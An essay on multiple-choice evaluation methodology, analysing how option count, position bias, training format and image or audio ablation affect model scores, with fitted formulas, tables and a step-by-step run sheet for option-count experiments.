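Position bias is a tendency to choose options by their place or letter rather than their content. Place and letter are hard to separate. In *PageRecall* (2026), a test of question answering from research papers, a system answered D on 22 of 50 questions. D was also the last option, so the system might have preferred either the letter or the final place. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that moving the correct answer around doesn't separate the two, because its letter changes with its place.

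Rotating the options, as in circular scoring, at least stops a favoured position from raising or lowering the average score by luck. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, rotated the options for 41 language models on tests with two, four or ten options. If a model picks the same content in every rotation of a question, it chooses each letter once, so any unevenness in its letter choices must come from questions on which it picks different content.

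Ok and colleagues call the share of such questions the flip rate, and separately measure how unevenly the changing answers are spread across the letters. Multiplying the two gives a common measure of position bias, so models with the same bias score may behave differently. One may change its answer often but favour A only slightly, while another rarely changes its answer but nearly always does so in favour of A.

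A flip rate that rises with the option count k isn't by itself a sign that the model has begun to guess, because the highest possible flip rate at a given accuracy also rises with k. A question can flip only if at least one of the model's k answers to it is wrong, so the flip rate can't exceed k × (1 − accuracy). A model with 95% accuracy can flip on at most 20% of four-option questions but on up to 50% of ten-option ones.

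Position bias on four-option questions in English has become small in the largest models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved every correct answer in MMLU to A, then to B, C and D. The accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, varied by 57 points when it saw five solved examples and answered directly, but by only about five when it reasoned step by step. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by two to eight points, depending on the prompt. Results were less consistent in other languages, and GPT-5.2's accuracy on Chinese questions varied by nearly 21 points even with step-by-step reasoning.

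Scores can swing more on ten-option questions. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) ran 13 open models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, first in its original order and then with every correct answer moved to the same letter, from A to J in turn. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 58.5% in the original order and averaged about 42% over the ten other runs, while Qwen3-30B stayed at about 74.5%. Rearranging the options lowered Phi-4's score far more than the know-or-guess model would predict for going from four options to ten.

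Position may not be the only cause, because Nowak and colleagues also moved the keys in the solved examples before each question, and those examples can affect a model's answers. On four-option questions made of random words, which have no right answer, GPT-OSS-20B chose the designated key about 95% of the time by copying the pattern in the examples. Some models may also have seen MMLU-Pro during training and memorized its original order.

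Nowak and colleagues removed the letters by putting an identical dash before every option and having the model write out its answer in full. A second program then matched the answer to the nearest option. Across five tests, this cut the variance in accuracy between option orderings to about a third on average. On MMLU-Pro the variance hardly changed, so letters don't seem to explain most of it there.

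Reasoning can even out a model's errors across the answer letters without making its answers stable. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) found that rotating the options changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer on 55% of MMLU questions when it answered directly and on 53% when it reasoned first. Yet reasoning reduced the standard deviation of its accuracy across positions of the correct answer from 5.6 points to 0.8. Because a model can have similar accuracy at every position and still give unstable answers, the flip rate (the share of questions on which its answer changes) is also worth reporting.

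Hanna and Feng also found a problem with reordering options. Of the 1,140 MMLU questions they sampled, 78 had an option such as "all of the above". That option was correct in 41 of the 78, and in 37 of those 41 it was option D. Moving it up the list changes what "above" refers to, and adding distractors above or below it can make it false.

### Option counts seen in training

A model can also do worse on long option lists because it was trained on short ones. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* tests this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. The researchers took 8,004 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro and randomly deleted distractors to make versions with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 options. They trained a separate copy of each model on each version, then tested every copy at all five option counts on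 1,413 other questions.

Llama-3.1-8B scored highest at every option count when it had been trained on questions with the same number of options. Qwen2-7B mostly followed this pattern, though the copy trained on four options, for example, scored highest on six-option questions. The larger Qwen2.5-14B scored 62.6% on ten-option questions before training, 62.9% after training with two options and 67.9% after training with ten.

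The effect on the option-count curve is easiest to see in two of the Llama copies. The table gives raw accuracy, with chance-corrected accuracy in brackets.

| Options in training | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 6 | k = 8 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3% (61%) | 67.8% (57%) | 60.5% (53%) | 54.3% (48%) | 52.4% (47%) |
| 10 | 77.0% (54%) | 69.8% (60%) | 63.3% (56%) | 60.2% (55%) | 58.6% (54%) |

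After training with two options, corrected accuracy falls steadily from 61% to 47%, which an evaluator would normally read as partial knowledge. After training with ten, it is 54% at both ends of the range and never above 60%, which is much closer to what the know-or-guess model predicts. Both copies started from the same model and were trained on the same questions and correct answers, so part of a curve's shape can come from the format used in training.

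A bias toward the letters A and B explains some of this. After training with two options, both models chose A and B too often on ten-option questions, even though the researchers had spread the correct answers evenly from A to J. Training with ten options nearly removed the bias. The copies trained with two options and with ten may also have learned different amounts. In a sample of responses, 24% of those to two-option questions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, compared with 10% of those to ten-option questions, so two-option training rewarded faulty reasoning more often.

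An evaluator can give an open model equal practice with each option count. When the researchers trained Llama on an equal mix of all five option counts, it scored within about one and a half points of the best copy at every count. Nobody outside the company can do this for a commercial model, or find out how many options its training questions had. The best available check is to take questions the model finds very easy and run them at every option count. If accuracy stays near 100%, as Gemini 3 Pro's did on the easy pool, the model can handle the format.

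### Thirty targets and thirty thousand answers

The hundred-option study tested five models on one spelling task in one language, with 30 targets, so its results may not carry over to other tasks. Spelling is also an unusual subject for this test because every option is a separate yes-or-no question, while in arithmetic a model that has worked out the answer can ignore the distractors.

The 30,000 answers per option count also make the study look more precise than it is. More trials on the same targets measure the difficulty of those targets better, but not the difficulty of other spelling errors. Lee and Son report both kinds of uncertainty. For A.X-4.0 with a hundred options from the full pool, the 95% interval for corrected accuracy is 54% to 59% if only the distractors and their order vary, and 38% to 74% if the targets vary too. For EXAONE, the two intervals are 13% to 14% and 4% to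 23%. Any claim about Korean spelling in general should use the wider intervals.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the general method, called clustered standard errors, for scores that come in related groups. Here each group is one question with all its repeats. When every question has the same number of repeats, the calculation is simple. The evaluator averages the repeats for each question, takes the standard deviation s of those averages, and divides by the square root of the number of questions n:

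standard error = s/√n.

The formula doesn't include the number of repeats. More repeats make each question's average steadier, which lowers s a little, but they can't remove the real differences between questions.

Spreading A.X-4.0's 30,000 answers over more targets would have been better. With 300 targets and 100 trials each, the model's wider interval would have shrunk from about ±18 points to about ±6, assuming the new targets varied as much as the old ones.

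With only 30 targets, even the wider intervals are rough. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for clustered standard errors, which tend to be too small with fewer. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the standard formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

### A run sheet

The steps below assume a test with up to 20 options.

1. **Questions.** Choose at least 300 questions that each have 19 checked distractors, and use the same questions at every option count. Drop any with options that refer to other options. If there are only nine good distractors per question, stop at ten options.
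2. **Option counts.** Use 2, 4, 10 and 20. Write down the curve that each way of answering predicts before running any model.
3. **Repeated draws.** Put each question's distractors in 20 different random orders. For each order, build nested sets by taking the first one, three, nine and then all 19.
4. **Key positions.** Over the 20 draws, put the key in each place equally often. That means ten times per place with two options, five times with four, twice with ten and once with 20. Shuffle the distractors around it.
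5. **Prompt.** Keep the wording, the kind of label and the temperature fixed. Leave out solved examples if the model can manage without them. Otherwise, give the examples the same number of options as the question, and spread their keys over the list.
6. **Length control.** Run the four-option prompts again with enough padding to match the 20-option ones. Use at least two kinds of padding, both in the language of the questions.
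7. **Format check.** Run about 50 very easy questions at every option count. If accuracy on these falls, find out why before interpreting the main curve.
8. **Records.** Save the content, label and place of every chosen option, and count the replies that the script couldn't read. Without the content, nobody can check later whether a popular distractor was actually right.
9. **Intervals.** Draw 300 questions at random with replacement, keeping all of a question's draws and option counts together. Recalculate the whole curve, repeat this 10,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the results. Hanna and Feng use this method for their flip rates, and *evalci* (2026) is a free Python library that resamples whole questions in the same way.
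10. **Differences.** To test a fall between two option counts, work out the fall for each question first and resample those. A question that is hard at both counts then adds no noise to the comparison.
11. **Report.** Give raw and chance-corrected accuracy at each option count, accuracy by place of the key, and the flip rate. Show the padded and very easy runs beside the main curve.

The main run comes to 24,000 prompts per model, which is fewer than Lee and Son used for a single option count.

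## Results for language models

A run like this gives an accuracy for each option count, and the evaluator then judges which predicted curve the scores follow. For ArchitectureIQ, Ren and colleagues found that the scores closely fit the know-or-guess model. They took the fitted value of *a* as the tested model's real judgement, but their follow-up experiments make that interpretation doubtful.

### Picking the best training recipe

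In each ArchitectureIQ question, a language model must pick which of several recipes for training a small neural network will do best on test data from an artificial dataset. Each recipe specifies the network's design, the amount of training and the optimizer, which is the rule that adjusts the network as it learns. To find the answer, Ren and colleagues run every recipe ten times with different random starts. They keep a question only if the winner's worst run beats every other recipe's best run.

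The main test has 500 questions with three recipes each. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored about 76%, while the best of ten human researchers scored 66% on 50 of the questions. On the rebuilt questions with 2, 3, 5 and 10 recipes, the know-or-guess formula accounted for at least 94% of the variation in the scores of each of four models (R² ≥ 0.94).

### Fitting the curve and checking the fit

The know-or-guess formula, accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)/k, is easy to fit by hand, because it rearranges to

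1 − accuracy = (1 − *a*)(1 − 1/k).

A plot of the error rate against 1 − 1/k should be a straight line through the origin with slope 1 − *a*. The least-squares slope is the sum of (1 − 1/k) × (1 − accuracy) over the option counts, divided by the sum of (1 − 1/k)².

For the two copies of Llama-3.1-8B from the last section, the best-fitting *a* is 0.51 for the one trained on two-option questions and 0.56 for the one trained on ten-option questions.

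| k | Two-option copy: measured | Fitted | Ten-option copy: measured | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3% | 75.7% | 77.0% | 77.8% |
| 4 | 67.8% | 63.6% | 69.8% | 66.7% |
| 6 | 60.5% | 59.5% | 63.3% | 63.0% |
| 8 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 60.2% | 61.2% |
| 10 | 52.4% | 56.3% | 58.6% | 60.1% |

The formula fits the ten-option copy fairly well. For the two-option copy, it predicts accuracy more than four points too low on short lists and three or four points too high on long ones. With 1,413 questions, the standard error of each score is only about 1.3 points, so the misfit is real. As the lists get longer, the two-option copy's accuracy falls faster than it would if the copy either knew each answer or guessed.

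The R² of the know-or-guess fit to the two-option copy's five scores is 0.87, but including the fixed point at k = 1 raises it to 0.96. A curve that know-or-guess describes poorly can therefore pass the 0.94 threshold.

Ren and colleagues included that point and did not fit any rival formula. Whether their result rules out the rivals depends on how strong the tested models are. If a model scored 76% with three options and followed Luce's rule, the know-or-guess formula would fit its scores at their five option counts with an R² of about 0.80. If the model compared normally distributed impressions instead, the R² would be 0.87. An R² of 0.94 would count against both rivals. But for a weaker model that compares impressions and scores 60% with three options, which was GPT-4o's score, the R² would be 0.95, even though the formula's predictions would be about eight points too low with two options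 and eight points too high with ten.

A better check is to fit each formula to the scores on the shorter lists of options and see which one predicts the score on the longest. If a model scores 76% with three options, the know-or-guess formula predicts 68% with ten, normal impressions 50% and Luce's rule 41%. These gaps are large enough to see even with 100 questions.

The requirement for a clear winner may also favour the know-or-guess curve. It is stricter for ten-recipe questions, where the best recipe must clearly beat nine rivals instead of one. If each recipe's test error falls at random between 0 and 1, and the best must beat the second best by at least 0.1, this filter keeps 81% of two-recipe questions but 35% of ten-recipe ones. It raises the average winning margin by a fifth with two recipes, from 0.33 to 0.40, but doubles it with ten, from 0.09 to 0.18. The remaining ten-recipe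 questions are much easier than a random sample, which raises the right-hand end of the curve and inflates *a*.

It isn't clear whether this happened. If Ren and colleagues cut every short question from a ten-recipe set that already had a clear winner, the filter would affect all option counts alike. The paper gives no protocol for the sweep. A footnote on the same page refers to a "strict construction protocol" in an appendix, but the appendix describes a different experiment, which varies the dataset and keeps the recipes fixed.

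### The same recipes with a different dataset

That experiment is the best evidence on what *a* measures. Ren and colleagues looked for pairs of datasets on which different recipes, out of the same three, worked best, and asked the models about both datasets. A model that can work out how the data affect training should change its answer between the two. If a model gives the same answer whatever the dataset, it can be right about at most one dataset in each pair, so it can't score above 50%.

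On 52 such pairs, four models scored between 46% and 50% and changed their answer only 6% to 23% of the time. When the same recipe won on both datasets, accuracy was between 81% and 95%.

A second set of 25 pairs, tested on 13 models, gave much the same result. The models picked the same recipe on both sides in 76% to 100% of the pairs. Only GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, scored above 50%, with 52%. Seven models never got both sides of a pair right, and no model did so on more than 12% of pairs. Random guessing would get both sides right 11% of the time.

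More reasoning made little difference. Ren and colleagues gave models the same 50 questions at settings from no reasoning to the maximum. Accuracy stayed about the same, but with 50 questions the standard error is about seven points, so they could have missed a modest gain. The stronger evidence is that the models mostly chose the same answers when they reasoned for longer.

All this suggests that the models rely largely on rules of thumb about recipes. One rule that Claude Opus 5 wrote down while solving the questions is to favour the optimizer that can move the network furthest from its starting point while keeping training stable. Suppose this rule identifies the winning recipe on 64% of questions, however long the list, and identifies no recipe on the rest, so the model guesses. The model's option-count curve would then be exactly the know-or-guess curve with *a* = 0.64, even though the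 model never considers the dataset, and *a* would be the share of questions on which the rule works.

Simple rules can answer many of the questions on this test. A small decision tree that relied mainly on learning rates, step sizes and the type of optimizer scored 61.8% on the main questions. On the second set of changed-dataset pairs, a decision tree trained on the main test scored 48%, the same as Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and two DeepSeek models.

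A rule of thumb can still be real knowledge. Pairs in which the dataset alone changes the winner were rare, so a model that ignores the dataset will usually lose little accuracy. The value of *a* may be a fair estimate of how often a model's judgement is right on questions like these, but it doesn't show that the model can work out how training will go.

### Five options against eleven

*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, by Song and colleagues, compares results with 5 and 11 answer options on tasks where a model can work out the answer before looking at the options. They used 300 arithmetic word problems and 300 short deduction puzzles, such as working out where some milk was before someone took it to the bedroom. The last option was always "Something else".

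GPT-4o and the two Llama models showed no significant difference between the two formats on arithmetic, but every model showed significant differences on deduction.

The sizes are more informative, especially in the version where "Something else" was never correct. In another version, every position held the correct answer equally often, so "Something else" was right on a fifth of the five-option problems but only an eleventh of the eleven-option problems. Most of the models did badly when it was right, which gave the eleven-option format an unfair advantage.

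The table compares the 11-option scores with what two formulas predict from the 5-option scores. It leaves out Llama 3.2 1B, which scored below chance with five options on both tasks.

| Task and model | 5 options | 11 options | Know-or-guess predicts | Luce's rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, GPT-4o | 91% | 92% | 90% | 81% |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3 8B | 77% | 74% | 74% | 58% |
| Arithmetic, GPT-3.5 | 84% | 72% | 81% | 67% |
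| Arithmetic, Gemma 7B | 67% | 46% | 63% | 45% |
| Deduction, GPT-4o | 80% | 77% | 77% | 62% |
| Deduction, Llama 3 8B | 70% | 64% | 66% | 48% |
| Deduction, GPT-3.5 | 38% | 37% | 30% | 20% |
| Deduction, Gemma 7B | 50% | 24% | 43% | 28% |

Llama 3 8B's accuracy on arithmetic fell by three points, the drop expected from a model that guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer. The drop wasn't statistically significant, but 300 problems are too few to reliably detect a change that small, so the result doesn't show that accuracy is independent of the number of options or that the model never guessed.

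GPT-4o's scores on both tasks are also close to the know-or-guess prediction, while Gemma's are much closer to Luce's rule. Gemma seems to have chosen among options that looked plausible, even on arithmetic.

Song and colleagues also had people check the models' written reasoning, which helps show whether accuracy fell in the reasoning or in the final choice. On arithmetic, Gemma reasoned correctly on 61% of the problems with five options and 56% with eleven, while the accuracy of its final choices fell by 22 points. With five options it chose correctly more often than it reasoned correctly, so some of its choices were lucky. With eleven it chose correctly less often than it reasoned correctly, and on at least a tenth of the problems it chose a wrong option despite correct reasoning.

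The deduction results are harder to interpret because the added distractors were different in kind from the original ones. The five-option lists used places such as "kitchen" and "garden", but there weren't enough of these for eleven options, so the longer lists also included words such as "beds" and "desk". A model can reject these words without following the story if it has learned that the answers are usually rooms. This may be why GPT-3.5's accuracy fell less than it would have if the model had been guessing.

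One of the deduction results is also uncertain. In the version where "Something else" was sometimes the right answer, the full results show GPT-4o falling 14.7 points, from 79.0% to 64.3%, but the summary table gives a fall of 4.7 points.

### When each option count has its own questions

Song and colleagues at least used the same problems at both option counts. Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) didn't set out to test guessing in *Foundational ASSIST*, but their results show what can go wrong when the problems differ between option counts. They gave language models school mathematics questions with the correct answer marked and asked which wrong answer students had chosen most often. The models therefore chose among each question's two, three or four distractors.

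| Model | 2 wrong answers | 3 wrong answers | 4 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guess | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46% | 34% | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 40% | 23% |
| Qwen3 Instruct | 52% | 50% | 15% |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 46% | 41% | 31% |

Worden and colleagues conclude that performance approaches chance as the number of distractors (wrong options) rises. But the questions with four distractors are different from those with two and may be harder for other reasons. Qwen3 Instruct also doesn't follow the trend. It scores about 2 points above chance with two distractors, 17 points above with three and nearly 10 points below with four.

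The percentages also imply that only 13 questions had four distractors, while about 46 had two and 169 had three. Llama's 23% is 3 right out of 13, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 54%. A cleaner test would take the questions with four distractors, keep the most popular distractor and delete others at random, so that each question had the same right answer at every option count.

### Other sweeps that kept the questions fixed

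Even a small change in the number of options can be informative if the questions stay the same. *SinhalaMMLU* (2025) tests models in Sinhala, partly on Sri Lankan school-leaving exams with five options per question. Randomly removing one wrong option raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 6.0 points and GPT-4o's by 5.5. Under the know-or-guess model, going from five options to four raises accuracy by (1 − *a*)/20, where *a* is the share of answers the model knows. The gain is five points for a model that knows nothing and 2.5 for one that knows half the answers. Luce's rule, which allows for partial knowledge, permits a gain of up to about seven points. Sampling error could explain the excess over five points, but both results fit partial knowledge better than the know-or-guess model.

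An evaluator who tests a model with two, three and four options can compare the two drops in accuracy. Under know-or-guess, adding a third option lowers accuracy by (1 − *a*)/6 and adding a fourth lowers it by (1 − *a*)/12, so the first drop should be twice the second. *CLEAR* reports both drops for medical questions. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Qwen 2.5 72B lost 7 points and then 4. Given the first drop, know-or-guess predicts a second of 3.5 points and Luce's rule predicts 6. On difficult real cases from a medical journal, the same model lost 10 points and then 7.1, where know-or-guess predicts 5 and Luce's rule 7.9. The second drop was closer to the know-or-guess prediction on the exam and to the Luce's rule prediction on the real cases, so a curve fitted to exam questions may not carry over to real cases.

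Pooling the options of several questions also lengthens the list. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, going from three questions per pool to six on a reading test lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 70% to 64% per question. The share of pools in which it answered every question correctly fell from 35% to 9%. Most of that fall comes from requiring more right answers at once, because independent answers at those accuracies would get 34% of three-question pools and 7% of six-question pools entirely right.

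The most careful curve fitting is in work on a much smaller model. Khan, Tiwari and R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, studied Laya, which reads a short text and a list of categories and gives each category a probability. They used nested sets of 2 to 35 categories and fitted

accuracy/(1 − accuracy) = v/(k − 1)^c.

When c is 1, this is Luce's rule, and when c is smaller, accuracy falls more slowly as options are added. The value of c was between 0.68 and 0.88 across two versions of Laya and four pools of questions.

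Khan and colleagues then fitted the formula on lists of up to six categories and used it to predict accuracy on lists of 7 to 12. Its average error was 0.6 points, compared with 3.1 for Luce's rule. It did much worse on a pool that mixed categories from five kinds of question, where it missed by 5 to 11 points on lists of more than 12. The texts were also synthetic, and a language model had labelled them.

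The same formula fits the Llama copy trained on two-option questions, with c at about 0.61 and every score within about a point of its prediction. This fit is far better than the know-or-guess fit, though having two adjustable numbers makes it easier to fit five scores.

Khan and colleagues also found that the correct answer's advantage over any given distractor grew as other options were added. Under Luce's rule, this advantage would stay the same, as it would if a longer list only added wrong answers to choose from. For Laya, at least, adding options changes how the model compares those already on the list.

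Long lists can also exceed the amount of text the software lets a model read. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) gives models the same 600 requests with 5 to 150 options. One model rejected the longest lists because 24 of the options fell past its limit. Laya's software shortens the options instead. On 24-option questions with long descriptions, the two versions of Laya scored 5% and 4%, against a chance level of 4.2%. When Khan and colleagues raised the limit from 192 tokens to 768, the version they had trained scored 38%. Its earlier score was near chance because the software had cut off the text that distinguished the options, and the built-in warning did not go off.

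## Results for models that take images or sound

A model can answer a question about a picture by using the picture or by choosing the option that seems most likely from the text alone. Accuracy can fall in either case as options are added, so a test with images or sound needs one more control than a text test, to detect answers based on the text alone.

### Four options against ten on MMMU-Pro

Yue and colleagues built MMMU-Pro from MMMU, a set of college-level questions with charts, diagrams and photographs. To remove questions that don't need the picture, they gave the text alone to four language models, ten times each. They dropped every question that at least three of the four models got right more than half the time, then sampled 1,800 of the rest. GPT-4o wrote extra answer options, Claude 3.5 filtered them and people reviewed them twice. The reviewers also removed 70 questions with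 no clear link to their pictures, leaving 1,730.

Random choice scores 24.9% on the four-option version and 12.8% on the ten-option version, because some questions in the latter have fewer than ten options. The paper also lists how far each model fell from its MMMU score, but that score comes from a different set of questions. The effect of adding options is the difference between the four-option and ten-option scores.

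Under the know-or-guess model, the error rate is proportional to one minus the chance level, so every model's error rate should grow by the same factor:

(1 − 0.128)/(1 − 0.249) = 1.161.

GPT-4o's score fell 10.7 points, from 64.7% with four options to 54.0% with ten. Fewer lucky guesses alone should have lowered it to 59.0%, so they account for 5.7 points of the fall, or about half.

| Model | 4 options | 10 options | Know-or-guess predicts | Share of the fall due to chance |
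|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 54.0% | 59.0% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 55.0% | 57.9% | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (August 2024) | 60.6% | 49.4% | 54.3% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.3% | 39.9% | 48.1% | 47% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 52.3% | 38.0% | 44.6% | 54% |
| InternVL2-8B | 42.6% | 32.5% | 33.4% | 92% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 34.8% | 25.3% | 24.3% | All of it |

Of the 22 models tested, only Qwen2-VL-2B scored above the prediction, and its lead of one point is within sampling error. Its score fell as one would expect if it knew about 14% of the answers and guessed the rest. This doesn't prove that it works this way, because a model with partial knowledge would also score about 25% if the added distractors were weak.

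GPT-4o's extra five points are nearly three standard errors, so bad luck is unlikely to explain them. A model that compares normally distributed impressions would score about 48% with ten options, and GPT-4o's score is roughly midway between that and the know-or-guess prediction. Yue and colleagues looked at questions that models got right with four options and wrong with ten, and found that the models often picked the closest answer without reaching a definite one, which suggests partial knowledge. But some of the added options could also be right, and the two scores may come from different prompts, because the paper reports the better of two prompts for each. The prompt matters a lot for some models. With ten options, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55.0% when it reasoned step by step and 42.7% when it answered directly.

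The paper's table also gives scores for human experts, whose middle group falls only from 82.1% to 80.8%. No expert took the ten-option test, so Yue and colleagues reused the experts' answers to the original questions. Where an expert hadn't written out a detailed solution, they replaced the answer with a random pick from the longer list. This assumes that experts who showed their work would never choose one of the added wrong options, so the small drop in human scores is assumed rather than measured.

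The model scores are now out of date. On a different image test from November 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.5% on two-option questions, and the best human average was 81.0%.

### People and models on the same image questions

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested people on the original and two-option versions of 192 questions. The questions came from four existing tests and originally had two to five options. Each two-option version kept the right answer and one wrong option chosen at random, so the wrong options were equally tempting on average in both versions. Separate groups of people answered the two versions. They saw each picture either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before the picture or only after it.

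Chance accuracy is 50% on the short version and about 25% on the original, so the know-or-guess model predicts an error rate about 1.5 times as high on the original.

| How people saw the picture | 2 options | Original options | Know-or-guess predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms, question after | 59.2% | 41.1% | 38.8% |
| 80 ms, question first | 62.3% | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| Own pace, question after | 67.2% | 51.0% | 50.8% |
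| Own pace, question first | 73.6% | 57.8% | 60.4% |

All four predictions are within three points of the measured score. Luce's rule does worse, predicting about 33% in the first row and 48% in the last. People seem to have mostly either known the answer or guessed, perhaps because many of these questions depend on a small detail that lets anyone who spots it answer correctly with any number of options. Anyone who misses it has little basis for choosing.

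The 20 vision models lost between 18 and 26 points when the number of options rose from two to four. The dual encoders, an older kind of model that turns the picture and each answer into separate lists of numbers and picks the closest match, fell to chance. A model that only guessed would lose 25 points, so guessing alone could explain a drop of that size. A similar drop in a strong model would need a further explanation. For example, if a model scored 90% with two options and then lost 18 points, fewer lucky guesses would explain only five of those points.

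### Three options against ten for sound

*MMAU-Pro* (Kumar, Sedláček and colleagues, 2025) tests models on speech, music and everyday sounds. For 177 of its questions, Kumar and colleagues compared giving models three answer options with giving them ten.

| Model | 3 options | 10 options | Know-or-guess predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guess | 33.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 51.4% | 37.8% | 34.4% |
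| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 43.5% | 38.9% | 23.7% |

Kumar and colleagues take the drops in accuracy as evidence that longer lists with stronger distractors are much harder and make models rely less on elimination, but a blind guesser's accuracy would also have dropped, by 23 points. Both models' accuracy dropped by less than the know-or-guess model predicts, and Qwen's chance-corrected accuracy rose from 15% to 32%. No mixture of knowing, eliminating and guessing could have produced this rise if the new distractors had been as tempting as the old ones.

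Weak distractors could explain it. Suppose Qwen follows Luce's rule, with a weight of 1 for each of the two original distractors. Its score of 43.5% then gives the correct answer a weight of 1.54. To get 38.9% with ten options, the seven added distractors need a weight of only about 0.06 each:

1.54/(1.54 + 2 + 7 × 0.06) = 38.9%.

On this account, Qwen got most of the questions wrong by choosing one of the first two distractors, and it almost never chose any of the seven added ones. A nearly flat curve at 40% then means that the model keeps choosing the same wrong answers. The same calculation for Audio Flamingo 3 gives each added distractor a weight of about 0.21.

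The scoring may also have helped to flatten the curve. Kumar and colleagues used another model to turn the reply and each option into lists of numbers, then counted the option nearest to the reply as the model's choice, rather than looking for a letter in the reply. If a model writes "a violin" without using the options much, adding seven more about drums and traffic won't change which option is nearest, so the score stays the same.

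The sample is small, so the exact weights are unreliable. Qwen went from about 77 right answers to about 69, and a difference of eight could easily be luck. Its score with ten options is about two and a half standard errors above the know-or-guess prediction, which is fairly good evidence against the know-or-guess model. Audio Flamingo 3's score is within one standard error of the prediction. The difference between the two models' drops in score is also within sampling error, so I wouldn't conclude that Qwen handles long lists better.

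Counting how often each model chose an added option could settle much of this. If Qwen chose one in only a few of its 108 or so mistakes, the added options were weak distractors. If it chose them often, they drew it away from some right answers, and it must have gained others on different questions.

### Running the test again without the image

None of these curves shows whether a model used the image or recording. The direct check is to remove the image and ask the same questions again.

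*VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial models on 2,548 Vietnamese questions from school exams, driving tests and IQ tests. The models received the question and options as text, first with the accompanying diagram, map or photograph and then without it. Average accuracy fell from 72.7% to 51.5% without the images, still about twice the 25.9% expected from random guessing. Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.0% without them.

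Only 7% of the questions could be answered fully from the text, so the text doesn't explain most of that success. Dang and colleagues sorted the replies of two models and found that Gemini 3 Pro used subject knowledge or ruled out implausible options on 78% of the questions, and guessed at random on 5%. In 253 cases, its reply described the question as remembered. Only 56 of these matched a real exam, and it got 54% of the 253 right. Dang and colleagues conclude that memorised questions play little part. The evidence is reasonable but incomplete, because a model can have memorised an answer without its reply showing it.

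Random guessing is therefore the wrong baseline for judging how much the picture contributes. A better one is the model's own score without the picture, b, which can replace 1/k in the usual correction:

image-corrected accuracy = (accuracy − b)/(1 − b).

The evaluator needs to measure b, the model's accuracy from the text alone, at every option count because it changes with the number of options. For example, a model might get the answer from the picture on 40% of questions, regardless of the number of options, and answer the rest from the text. Its accuracy from the text alone might be 50% with four options and 30% with ten.

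| | 4 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the image | 70% | 58% |
| Accuracy without the image | 50% | 30% |
| Corrected for random guessing | 60% | 53% |
| Corrected for the run without the image | 40% | 40% |

The score under the ordinary correction falls because the model's guesses from the text have got worse, although it uses the picture equally well both times. Such a fall would normally suggest partial knowledge of what the picture shows. If the six added options are instead implausible enough to reject without the picture, the model scores 70% with both four and ten options, even though it used the picture on just two questions in five. An evaluator can't tell these cases apart from a single run without the image at four options. The correction assumes that the questions the model solves from the picture are as easy to guess from the text as the others.

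Kumar and colleagues ran a similar check on MMAU-Pro by replacing the recordings with noise. Their averages include some questions without answer options, so the corrections below are approximate.

| Test and model | With image or sound | Without | Corrected for random guessing | Corrected for the run without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMMU, average of five models | 72.7% | 51.5% | 63% | 44% |
| VMMU, Gemini 3 Pro | 87.9% | 64.0% | 84% | 66% |
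| MMAU-Pro, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 52.2% | 30.6% | 38% | 31% |
| MMAU-Pro, Audio Flamingo 3 | 51.7% | 47.2% | 37% | 9% |

The two audio models have almost the same score with real sound, but Audio Flamingo 3 loses less than five points when noise replaces it. Kumar and colleagues interpret the noise results as a sign that the models use the audio and that the questions reveal little about their answers. That interpretation fits Qwen much better than Audio Flamingo 3. It isn't clear what Audio Flamingo 3 used to answer the questions with noise, because five text-only language models scored between 16% and 33% on the same test. Its 14-point fall from three options to ten may reflect how it processes the options more than how it processes sound. Testing this would require running the same 177 questions with noise at both option counts.

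Without the image, some models refuse to answer, and Yue and colleagues had to insist on an answer when they filtered MMMU-Pro. Other models choose by an option's position. Loginova, Shekhar and colleagues (2024) gave video models black frames in *Addressing Blind Guessing* and found that one of them, Video-LLaMA, tended to ignore options after the third. The correct answer should therefore be in the same position in the runs with and without the image.

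In VMMU, 42% of the wrong answers that models gave with the picture matched the answers they had given without it. Dang and colleagues take this to mean that the picture didn't change the model's first guess. Some of these matches must be coincidence, though. If the two answers were unrelated and spread evenly, they would match about 25% of the time with four options and 10% with ten. So a fall in this figure as options are added wouldn't show that models were using the picture more.

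Typed options are safer for an option-count test, because when the options are part of the picture, a longer list also means more small print to read. VMMU originally showed each question as a single page image, and typing out the text separately raised the average score of 11 models by eight points. The difference was much larger for VILA-1.5-40B on MMMU-Pro, where it scored 35.9% with ten typed options and 14.1% with the options in a screenshot.

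### When the options give the answer away

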